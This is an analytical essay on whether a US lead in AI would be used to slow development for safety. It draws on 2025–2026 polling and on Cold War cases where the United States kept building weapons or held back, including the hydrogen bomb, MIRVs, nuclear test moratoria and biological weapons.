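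A leader that slows down gives something up, so polls that ask people about trade-offs are more useful. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a poll on the trade-off between speed and mistakes, and *Trump and AI*, an online poll of September 2026, had people choose between safety and innovation. Neither question mentioned China, but those reported by Balara (2025) in *Fox News Poll* and Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* did.

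| Poll | Who answered | Cautious option | Faster option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Americans | Create AI slowly and get it right first time, even if breakthroughs come later | Develop it quickly, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% for caution |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Prioritise safety | Prioritise innovation | 76% to 12% for safety |
| Balara, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for caution |
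| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the US may lose its lead to China | Avoid stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |

Naming China seems to make little difference to support for caution, since about four in five people chose caution in the Fox News poll and 77 percent did in the Axios poll. But the polls used different samples and questions and took place seven months apart. To isolate the effect, one pollster would have to test each wording on a random half of the same sample.

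The Fox question also let people assume that the US could be careful and stay ahead. The Change Research survey that Swartz describes was tougher because its cautious option included losing the lead. Swartz does not give the size of the majority, so support may well have been lower than in the other polls. Even with that wording, more Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them, though Republicans were more opposed than other voters.

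Voters care about the lead when pollsters ask about it separately. Gallup found that 79 percent thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also found strong support for keeping an edge over China. In a March 2025 Change Research survey, a majority wanted to slow China's AI development, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive.

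Competing with China ranks lower when people rate several goals side by side. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the September survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. So the combination of staying ahead and using the lead to be careful, which the argument for export controls relies on, would probably be popular.

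Voters' support for a real slowdown is less clear, because most of these questions are about rules. Alexander estimates that the rules under debate in 2025 would shorten the US lead by only a few days. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to testing support for a slowdown. The institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved such systems safe.

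Voters preferred the ban on AI progress to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. In a separate question, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That question did not mention rivals or any drawback to waiting, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

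The public's preference has had little influence on the President. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, and that 67 percent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. In *Trump and AI*, 76 percent of voters put safety first, but only 13 percent thought Trump did. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, cited in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters thought both the administration and Congress took AI's risks too lightly.

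Politicians can ignore a large majority if it has no obvious way to punish them. In the September survey, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party. However, *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reported in May that 77 percent of respondents called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. AI became an issue in the November 2026 elections, but the dispute Ortutay and Sanders saw in major races beforehand was over data centres, and a candidate can oppose a data centre without taking a position on how fast the labs should go.

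## Strategic technologies the United States kept building while ahead

Several times between 1944 and 1974, the United States led its rivals in developing a dangerous weapon while some of its scientists and officials urged it to stop or wait. In four of the best-documented cases, it kept building. These cases show what people did with a real lead, but they are not a random sample. American leaders held back at other times, such as by pausing nuclear tests and giving up biological weapons.

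In each of the four cases, the US government controlled the whole American programme. A president who wanted to slow down might have had to overrule his generals, but unlike an AI company, he did not have to worry that another American project would overtake his. The cases are therefore mainly evidence about whether leaders were willing to give up some of their lead.

### The atomic bomb after Germany gave up

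The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Germany. Many of its physicists had fled Europe and feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Hitler decided against a large programme in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans did not know this, and the article argues that the scientists were right to press for a bomb on the evidence they had in 1942.

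British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get an atomic bomb, but they made little effort to alert the Americans, and the Americans did not accept the information they received (Federation of American Scientists, 1994). In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, who led an American mission to investigate German nuclear research, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Race for the Bomb*). Work at the Los Alamos laboratory continued, and the Americans tested their first bomb eight months later.

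Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the atomic bomb project in 1944. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at a dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat already suspected that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready, but he stayed for several more months because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut, as he explained in a passage that Underwood (2009) quotes in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

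Security officers had a file accusing Rotblat of spying. He showed that the accusations were false, but the officers still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. From earlier and later conversations, he learned why others with similar doubts had stayed. Most often they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no such doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is Rotblat's recollection forty years later, but none of these motives depended on Germany being close behind.

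The project's purpose had also changed. The museum quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a first-strike weapon to use against Japan. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition organised by the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project. It called for the US to use the bomb only after Japan had refused to surrender.

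The Soviet Union, the second country to build an atomic bomb, tested its first one four years and six weeks after the United States did, having caught up partly through espionage. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on what such races might teach people who work on AI, suggests that the wartime rush brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the cost. That is a guess, but it illustrates how a leader's speed can also help its rival.

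### The hydrogen bomb

In 1945, most American atomic scientists expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, fit that forecast but still shocked most officials. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies in government proposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

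The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers about the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb, though they saw a better than even chance of success within five years. Six wanted the US to give it up unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also condemned it, calling it "an evil thing", but wanted the US to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to build it.

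Both groups argued that if the Soviets built and used a hydrogen bomb, the US could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs, so neither group relied on Soviet restraint. The committee also recommended building more plants for bomb material and developing atomic bombs for the battlefield. It proposed to give up one weapon while staying ahead in the others, a much smaller sacrifice than halting all nuclear work.

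Supporters of the Super replied that the Soviets would build one sooner or later, so a country that gave it up would become a second-class power at best. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, and most of his fellow commissioners sided with the scientists. President Truman did not, and in January 1950 he ordered the programme to go ahead. Both countries then tested a series of very large bombs:

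| Date | Country | Test | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | US | First hydrogen bomb design, known as Mike | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | US | Very large atomic bomb, known as King | 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Bomb with some fusion fuel | Almost 0.5 megatons |
| March 1954 | US | Hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry, known as Bravo | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true hydrogen bomb | A few megatons |

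The American lead in true hydrogen bombs was therefore about three years. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, later estimated what the US would have lost by following the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and tested the same bomb in August 1953 as they actually did. The US would have detected that test and started a crash programme. If the programme had taken as long as the real one after Truman's order, it would have produced a hydrogen bomb in April 1956. York thought September 1955 was possible, because by then computers were better and American scientists would have known more about fusion.

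In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so the US would have been between two months ahead and five months behind. He did not think this gap mattered much. Building a large stock of bombs takes years after the first test, the US had more production capacity, and it could have relied on the half-megaton atomic bomb in the meantime.

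York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958. The Mike test showed them that a far larger bomb was possible, and its fallout may have given them clues to the design. Waiting would also have let Eisenhower and Khrushchev try to negotiate a ban, though York put the chance of success well below 50%.

Truman's decision still has a serious defence. York himself reports that both countries started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950, after years of study. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) point out in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that even the 1953 Soviet bomb was a usable weapon that aircraft could drop. The committee's majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would succeed within a decade, but the Soviets needed only six years. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee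 Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after a workable design appeared in 1951, largely because he thought a Soviet bomb was inevitable.

This defence makes it very unlikely that American restraint alone would have stopped the Soviets, but it does not refute York, who had already assumed that they would carry on. A better objection is that York made his estimate knowing how events turned out. In January 1950, Truman could not have known that a half-megaton atomic bomb would work, or how quickly Soviet physicists would find the right design. York's plan also depended on detecting a Soviet test at once. A nuclear explosion spreads fallout that other countries can collect, but a Chinese lab could make an advance in AI without leaving such a trace.

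### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October, it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. American missile tests failed in June and December. In November, a presidential commission warned of a growing Soviet advantage, and politicians and journalists began to speak of a "missile gap". Analysts feared that Soviet missiles could destroy the American bomber fleet on the ground.

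The US was in fact ahead throughout. Its first ICBM was ready for use in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. American estimates of Soviet strength were often too high by a factor of ten or more:

| Date of estimate | Source | Period it covered | Estimated Soviet ICBMs | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
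| Late 1957 | Air Force | 1960 | 500 | 2 |
| Late 1957 | CIA | 1960 | 100 | 2 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | End of 1960 | 36 | 2 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | Mid-1961 | 100 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | About 50 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate of the intelligence agencies | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | 4 |

The US had about 40 ICBMs in 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that US intelligence agencies had counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs that year. The US State Department's text of the *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) gives a wider range of 10 to 25, because the agencies allowed for sites they had not found. Historians such as Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, accept four as the true number.

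The high estimates helped the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, and Democrats, who wanted to show that President Eisenhower had neglected the country's defence. Eisenhower and his defence secretaries took a calmer view of the balance, and Army and Navy intelligence also disagreed with the Air Force. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy said the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s, although officials had given him lower figures in open and closed hearings.

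Khrushchev encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap by boasting that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". American analysts added to it by estimating how many missiles the Soviets could build, and members of Congress and the press compared that figure with the number the US planned to build. The Defense Department did not give Congress an estimate of what the Soviets would probably build until January 1960. In its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA concluded that its estimates had contributed to the scare but had not caused it. It blamed the Soviet successes of 1957 and the public comparisons, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

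Assumptions about Soviet aims did as much damage as the wrong estimates of Soviet forces. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that he and his colleagues saw the Soviet leaders as "Hitler with nuclear weapons" and assumed they would rush to build a force able to destroy the US. When he learned the real size of the Soviet force, he concluded that they had deliberately passed up their only chance to build one.

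The intelligence agencies had a less reassuring explanation. They thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to skip their clumsy first missile and wait for a better one, but still wanted several hundred missiles. The Soviet build-up came later, and a 1972 arms agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 ICBMs and the US 1,054.

The US reached its total of 1,054 missiles by 1967, so it added most of them after learning that the Soviets were behind. Belfield thinks the scare led to large missile forces around five years earlier than they would otherwise have been built. But American planners in 1961 could expect a Soviet build-up and might have wanted many of the missiles anyway.

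### Missiles with several warheads

In the late 1960s, American engineers developed the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The US first tested it in August 1968. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who wrote that by 1970 the US was ready to deploy MIRVs while the Soviets had not even started testing.

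Opponents thought MIRVs would make nuclear war more likely. With several warheads on each missile, a country could use a few of its missiles to destroy many of the enemy's in their silos, so each side would be tempted to fire first in a crisis. A ban was practical only until testing was finished. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but nobody could count the warheads inside a deployed missile from a distance, and the Soviets refused to let inspectors in.

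In April 1969, Senator Edward Brooke urged President Nixon to propose that both sides immediately stop testing. Gerard Smith, who led the government's arms control agency, wanted to go further and "stop where we are" by freezing missile numbers and banning both MIRVs and missile defences. His agency predicted that the Soviets could fit their largest missiles with up to eight warheads each by 1978. In April 1970, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution, which called for a suspension of new deployments but did not bind the president.

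*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses government records to trace why these efforts failed. Nixon wanted to preserve America's technological edge, partly because the United States could no longer have far more missiles than the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to put his proposal to the Soviets.

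The White House still wanted to satisfy Congress, so it offered the Soviets a ban with on-site inspections, which it expected them to refuse. The offer prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, which suited the Americans because they already had a working design. The Soviets still had to test theirs, so they proposed to prohibit production and deployment but allow testing.

The Soviets began deploying MIRVs in 1974, four years earlier than the arms control agency had forecast, and added about 500 warheads a year to their ICBMs. That December, Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In 1979 he told senators that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. William Hyland, a former Kissinger aide, later called the refusal to ban them a "truly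 fateful decision" that had harmed American security.

Michael Krepon, an arms control expert, doubts that Kissinger overlooked the consequences. In July 1970, Kissinger warned Nixon in a memo that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets had MIRVs. In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Krepon argues that officials understood and accepted the risks. In 1985, Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, defended MIRVs as the only affordable answer at a time when the Soviets were adding 200 to 300 new missiles a year and Congress disliked defence spending.

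A ban might have failed in any case. Hyland doubted that Nixon could have forced one through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept it, along with strict limits on missile defences. Since Nixon never made a serious offer, nobody can know how the Soviets would have replied.

### Why the leaders kept building

It was safer for officials to doubt a lead than to trust it, because overestimating a rival would waste money while underestimating one might lose a war. This was especially true when the people estimating the rival's strength benefited from high estimates. AI companies that want lighter rules have a similar interest in making the race with China look close.

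The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also cites AI expert Missy Cummings's warning that countries can easily fake advances in AI. Chinese companies that publish their models cannot exaggerate those models' abilities for long, because anyone can test them. American officials have much less evidence about the models that Chinese companies do not publish.

Better intelligence would remove only some of this doubt. Goudsmit could establish that Germany had no bomb but could not rule out Rotblat's shortcut. Similarly, an American lab could know exactly how good today's Chinese models are and still fear that a new method would let a rival jump ahead during a pause.

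Putting off a decision usually helped those who wanted to build, because the work went on in the meantime. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American national output in 1944, and its leaders had little reason to abandon it just before they could test the result. The military had carried out seven MIRV test flights on one type of missile by June 1969 and planned 21 more within a year. Nixon's government didn't open talks with the Soviets until November, and each test before then made a ban on testing less useful. If an AI company kept training a model while its executives argued about a warning sign, the delay would similarly help those who wanted to continue.

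Programmes also outlived their original purpose. American officials had justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Soviets stopped expanding their only such system in 1968, which gave the US at least three years to spare, according to a 1971 statement in the Congressional Record. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile defences, but the US kept its MIRVs to offset the growing number of Soviet missiles. The US had similarly built the atomic bomb to deter Hitler and then chose a new target. Officials could likewise come to see a lead in AI as a military or commercial asset and not want to give it up, even if supporters of export controls had won it for the sake of safety.

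The people who argued for restraint could only advise. A majority of the Atomic Energy Commission supported Oppenheimer's committee, and 72 senators supported Brooke, but in both cases the president could ignore them. American voters who want slower AI development are in much the same position.

An AI system that its makers cannot control would threaten them too, so an American leader would have a selfish reason to slow down that Truman lacked, since a hydrogen bomb mainly threatens the enemy. Slowing down AI for safety would also require a delay of only some months, whereas most of Oppenheimer's committee wanted the US never to build the hydrogen bomb. Brooke's proposal was closer to using a lead in AI to slow down. He asked for a halt to testing when the US was years ahead, and Nixon refused.

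## Strategic technologies the United States held back while ahead

At other times the United States stopped work on a dangerous technology while it was ahead, in some cases without any promise that its rivals would stop too. Three of the five main cases concern weapons. The other two concern biological research with little military use, but they resemble a safety slowdown in AI more closely, because the researchers feared losing control of their own experiments. In a sixth case, the US and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit missile defences.

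### Biological weapons

The US began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, and by the 1960s it had stocks of bacteria and toxins ready for use. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* that the US would give them up. The formal order, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limited research to defence. Nixon did not make these decisions conditional on Soviet actions.

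Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that the US could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of developing offensive biological weapons, but Nixon overruled them in 1969. That year he also refused to suspend tests of multiple-warhead missiles, which he valued far more than biological weapons.

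However, Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that secret American field trials had shown biological weapons could kill on a mass scale. It suggests that American planners feared poor countries would acquire them as a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons, and that Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that the weapons were not worth the effort. If so, he gave up a lead in biological weapons partly to protect a more important lead in nuclear weapons.

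In 1972 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

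The United States has held back from biological weapons for 57 years, even though its main rival, the Soviet Union, cheated for about the first two decades. The US could accept falling behind because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Soviet officials also had trouble verifying American restraint, because Nixon's order allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it.

### Nuclear tests

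A country that stops testing nuclear weapons largely gives up developing new designs. By late 1958 the US had carried out nearly 200 tests, more than twice as many as the Soviet Union, and fallout had alarmed people in many countries. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. President Eisenhower let American scientists hurry through their own tests, 77 that year, and then halted testing on 31 October. The Soviets tested twice more in early November before they stopped.

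This pause rested on public statements, with no treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the US was free to resume testing but would give notice first. Meanwhile, the Los Alamos laboratory ran dozens of secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which officials did not count as tests. On 1 September 1961, 34 months into the pause, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at 50 megatons. The US resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet series began.

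President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the US would never again offer a moratorium on nuclear tests without inspections. But in June 1963 he promised that the US would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and within two months the US, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. Countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, so Kennedy did not need the inspections that a ban on small underground tests would have required.

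The present US moratorium on nuclear testing began in 1992. The US carried out its last test on 23 September, and Congress then imposed a nine-month halt, which President George H. W. Bush opposed but signed as part of a larger spending bill. President Clinton extended the halt and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Republican senators argued that a ban would hamper the modernisation of American weapons and that adversaries would cheat, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never come into force.

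The US kept its moratorium on nuclear testing even though other countries tested. China and France continued testing until 1996, India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. North Korea's 2017 test was the last by any country, according to *30 years later* (Hall, 2026). Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023.

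The US gave up little with its moratorium on nuclear tests, because by 1992 it had carried out about 1,030, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and fewer than 50 by China. It now maintains its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the US resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. The moratorium therefore protects the American lead, whereas an AI company that slowed down alone would lose some of its lead.

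In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan to resume testing, and the Council on Foreign Relations reported in September 2026 that the US had not resumed it. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but NNSA (2026) describes it as a chemical explosion meant to help detect foreign tests.

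American officials accuse China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, with a yield equal to about 10 tons of TNT. They believe China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, so that less of the shock wave reached distant sensors. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, said in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the monitoring data were inconclusive. The test ban treaty provides for short-notice inspections that might settle such disputes, but they cannot begin until the US and eight other countries ratify it.

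A country can suspect a rival of cheating on a nuclear test moratorium for years without being able to prove it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The administration had also reportedly discussed letting American and Chinese officials visit each other's test sites. Its suspicions had weakened its support for the moratorium but had not yet led it to test.

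### Two pauses in biology

In 1973 researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some biologists feared that they might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer viruses. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

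The letter had no legal force, but a biologist who ignored it would have risked losing grants and standing. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter containment for riskier ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued detailed rules in June 1976. The full pause lasted about seven months, and those who stopped had a clear idea of what would let them start again.

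The delay was a sacrifice for American laboratories, which led the field and competed for discoveries. The technique was also commercially promising enough that Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause. But the scientists were not racing a hostile government. The Soviet weapons programme was beginning to use genetic engineering at around the same time, and the norms of academic biology did not stop it.

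The second pause was on gain-of-function research, in which scientists change a virus in ways that can make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2011, laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands reported making a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples, and NIH staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

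In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers already doing them to pause. NIH later exempted several projects. The funding pause applied only to federal money, so laboratories with other funding could continue. The government did not make the pause depend on what other countries did. It ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for the most dangerous proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, pending a new policy.

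Both pauses were short compared with the renunciation of biological weapons, and they delayed the work without abolishing it.

### Anti-satellite missiles

A missile that destroys a satellite scatters debris that can damage other satellites for years. The US destroyed one of its own satellites this way in 1985 and another in 2008. China did the same in 2007 and India in 2019. In November 2021 Russia blew up an old satellite, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

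On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the US would no longer conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. More than 30 other countries have since made the same pledge, and 155 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting it that December. Russia and China voted against the resolution and have not made the pledge, although neither destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after the American announcement. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

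The US gave up very little by pledging not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It had already shown that its missiles could hit a satellite, and the pledge lets it keep, improve and test them without hitting one. It also depends on satellites more than its rivals do, so it gains more from orbits free of debris. A later president can drop the pledge because it is a policy, not a law.

### A limit both sides negotiated

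In these cases the US either acted alone or relied on informal promises. By contrast, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, set exact limits on both countries' missile defences. Each could have two sites with 100 interceptor missiles apiece, and a later agreement cut this to one site. Both governments feared that a race in defences would push each to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's.

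Compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was fairly easy to check. Missile defences need large radars and launch sites that satellites can photograph, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 the US spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviets admitted the violation. The Soviets' secret biological weapons programme, which left far less for satellites to photograph, went unproven for more than 15 years.

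The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. The US has held back for longer on biological weapons and nuclear testing, so the formal agreement did not make American restraint last longer. It did give each side evidence that the other was broadly complying.

### What the cases had in common

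The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and the present one are separate entries here because the US had different reasons for them.

| Technology | Military value at the time | Substitutes | Cost of stopping | Checking rivals | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Proven in trials, but hard to control | Nuclear weapons | Low | Very hard | Nixon |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | High | Existing designs | Moderate: delayed new warheads | Easy for large tests, hard for small underground ones | Eisenhower |
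| Nuclear tests, since 1992 | Lower after the Cold War | Simulations and laboratory experiments | Low after 1,030 tests | Easier, except for very small tests | Congress, then Clinton and his successors |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | None yet for the US | Less risky experiments | Some months of research | Hard, but scientists publish results | Scientists |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Little | Safer studies of the same viruses | Low for the country, high for a few laboratories | Hard | White House |
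| Destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Moderate | Tests that hit nothing, jamming | Very low | Easy: debris is visible | Biden administration |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Doubtful | Threat of retaliation | Moderate | Easy | Nixon, Brezhnev and the Senate |

The US gave up little by stopping in most of these cases. It gave up the most militarily in the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, which was also the only pause to collapse because a rival resumed. Being able to check for cheating seems to matter less than one might expect, since the US has kept its promise on biological weapons although it had very little ability to inspect Soviet laboratories. It could do so because Soviet cheating did not put American security at much risk. If a rival's cheating could be decisive, a country in the lead would need far better ways to detect it.

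### The technologies nobody built

The table's seven rows cannot show how often leaders hold back, partly because restraint is harder to notice than a new weapon. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control, while a quietly cancelled project gets a footnote at most. Edward Teller, who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, also planned a 10,000-megaton bomb, a thousand times as powerful as the first American hydrogen bomb, but it never got beyond the planning stage.

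Maas also notes that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The US gave up radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and several space-based missile defences. He warns that historians can misread such decisions by assuming that a technology nobody built was never practical. He argues that governments sometimes held back because of risk, treaties or public pressure, and did so more often than their apparent interests would predict.

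Searching for unbuilt technologies creates the opposite bias, because many were simply bad ideas, and listing them makes dropping them look like restraint. Nuclear aircraft, for example, were expensive and dangerous. Maas also counts the decline of early electric cars, which he attributes partly to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries may have mattered as much. He described the roughly 160 cases on his longer list as candidates, many of which needed further study.

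AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. By 2023, its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated examples: nuclear power in some countries, geoengineering to cool the planet, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Weapons appeared only among the cases the group had not yet investigated.

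Very large sums were at stake in these examples. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Safety rules raised the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold. But the group questions how tempted anyone was, because most of the benefits would have gone to the public. A company could not easily charge people for cooling the planet, but it can charge them for using the best AI model.

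The research on restraint shows that the four weapons programmes the US pushed ahead with are a misleading sample on their own, but it does not provide a rate of restraint that anyone could apply to AI.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The United States has most often held back technologies that were of doubtful use or easy to replace, and AI is neither. Frontier models already bring in billions of dollars, and the Pentagon wants them too. By 1992 American weapon designers had little left to learn from another nuclear test, but each new generation of AI models can do much more than the last. Nixon gave up anthrax weapons while keeping nuclear ones, but a president who slowed AI would have nothing comparable to fall back on if China did not slow down.

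Maas reaches a similar judgement about what made unilateral restraint possible in the past. Abandoned projects often took a long time to develop without yielding profitable products along the way, were run by a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. AI may be becoming unpopular, since most Americans now think it is developing too fast. The other two factors still favour development, because several companies share the American lead and earn money from AI as they develop it.

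Compliance would also be hard to check. AI Impacts points out that inspectors would soon recognise a nuclear power plant under construction, but might not be able to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine. It adds that past risks mostly grew with the amount of a technology in use, so partial compliance still helped. If a single AI system could endanger the world, restraint by most developers might not be enough.

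Some precedents are more encouraging. American presidents have kept the nuclear test moratorium for more than three decades, even though five other countries tested and the Senate refused to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Generals and senators argued that rivals would cheat, as people now argue about China, but they lost. Biological weapons were also more useful than Nixon's decision to renounce them implied, so it is too simple to say that the US gives up only what does not work.

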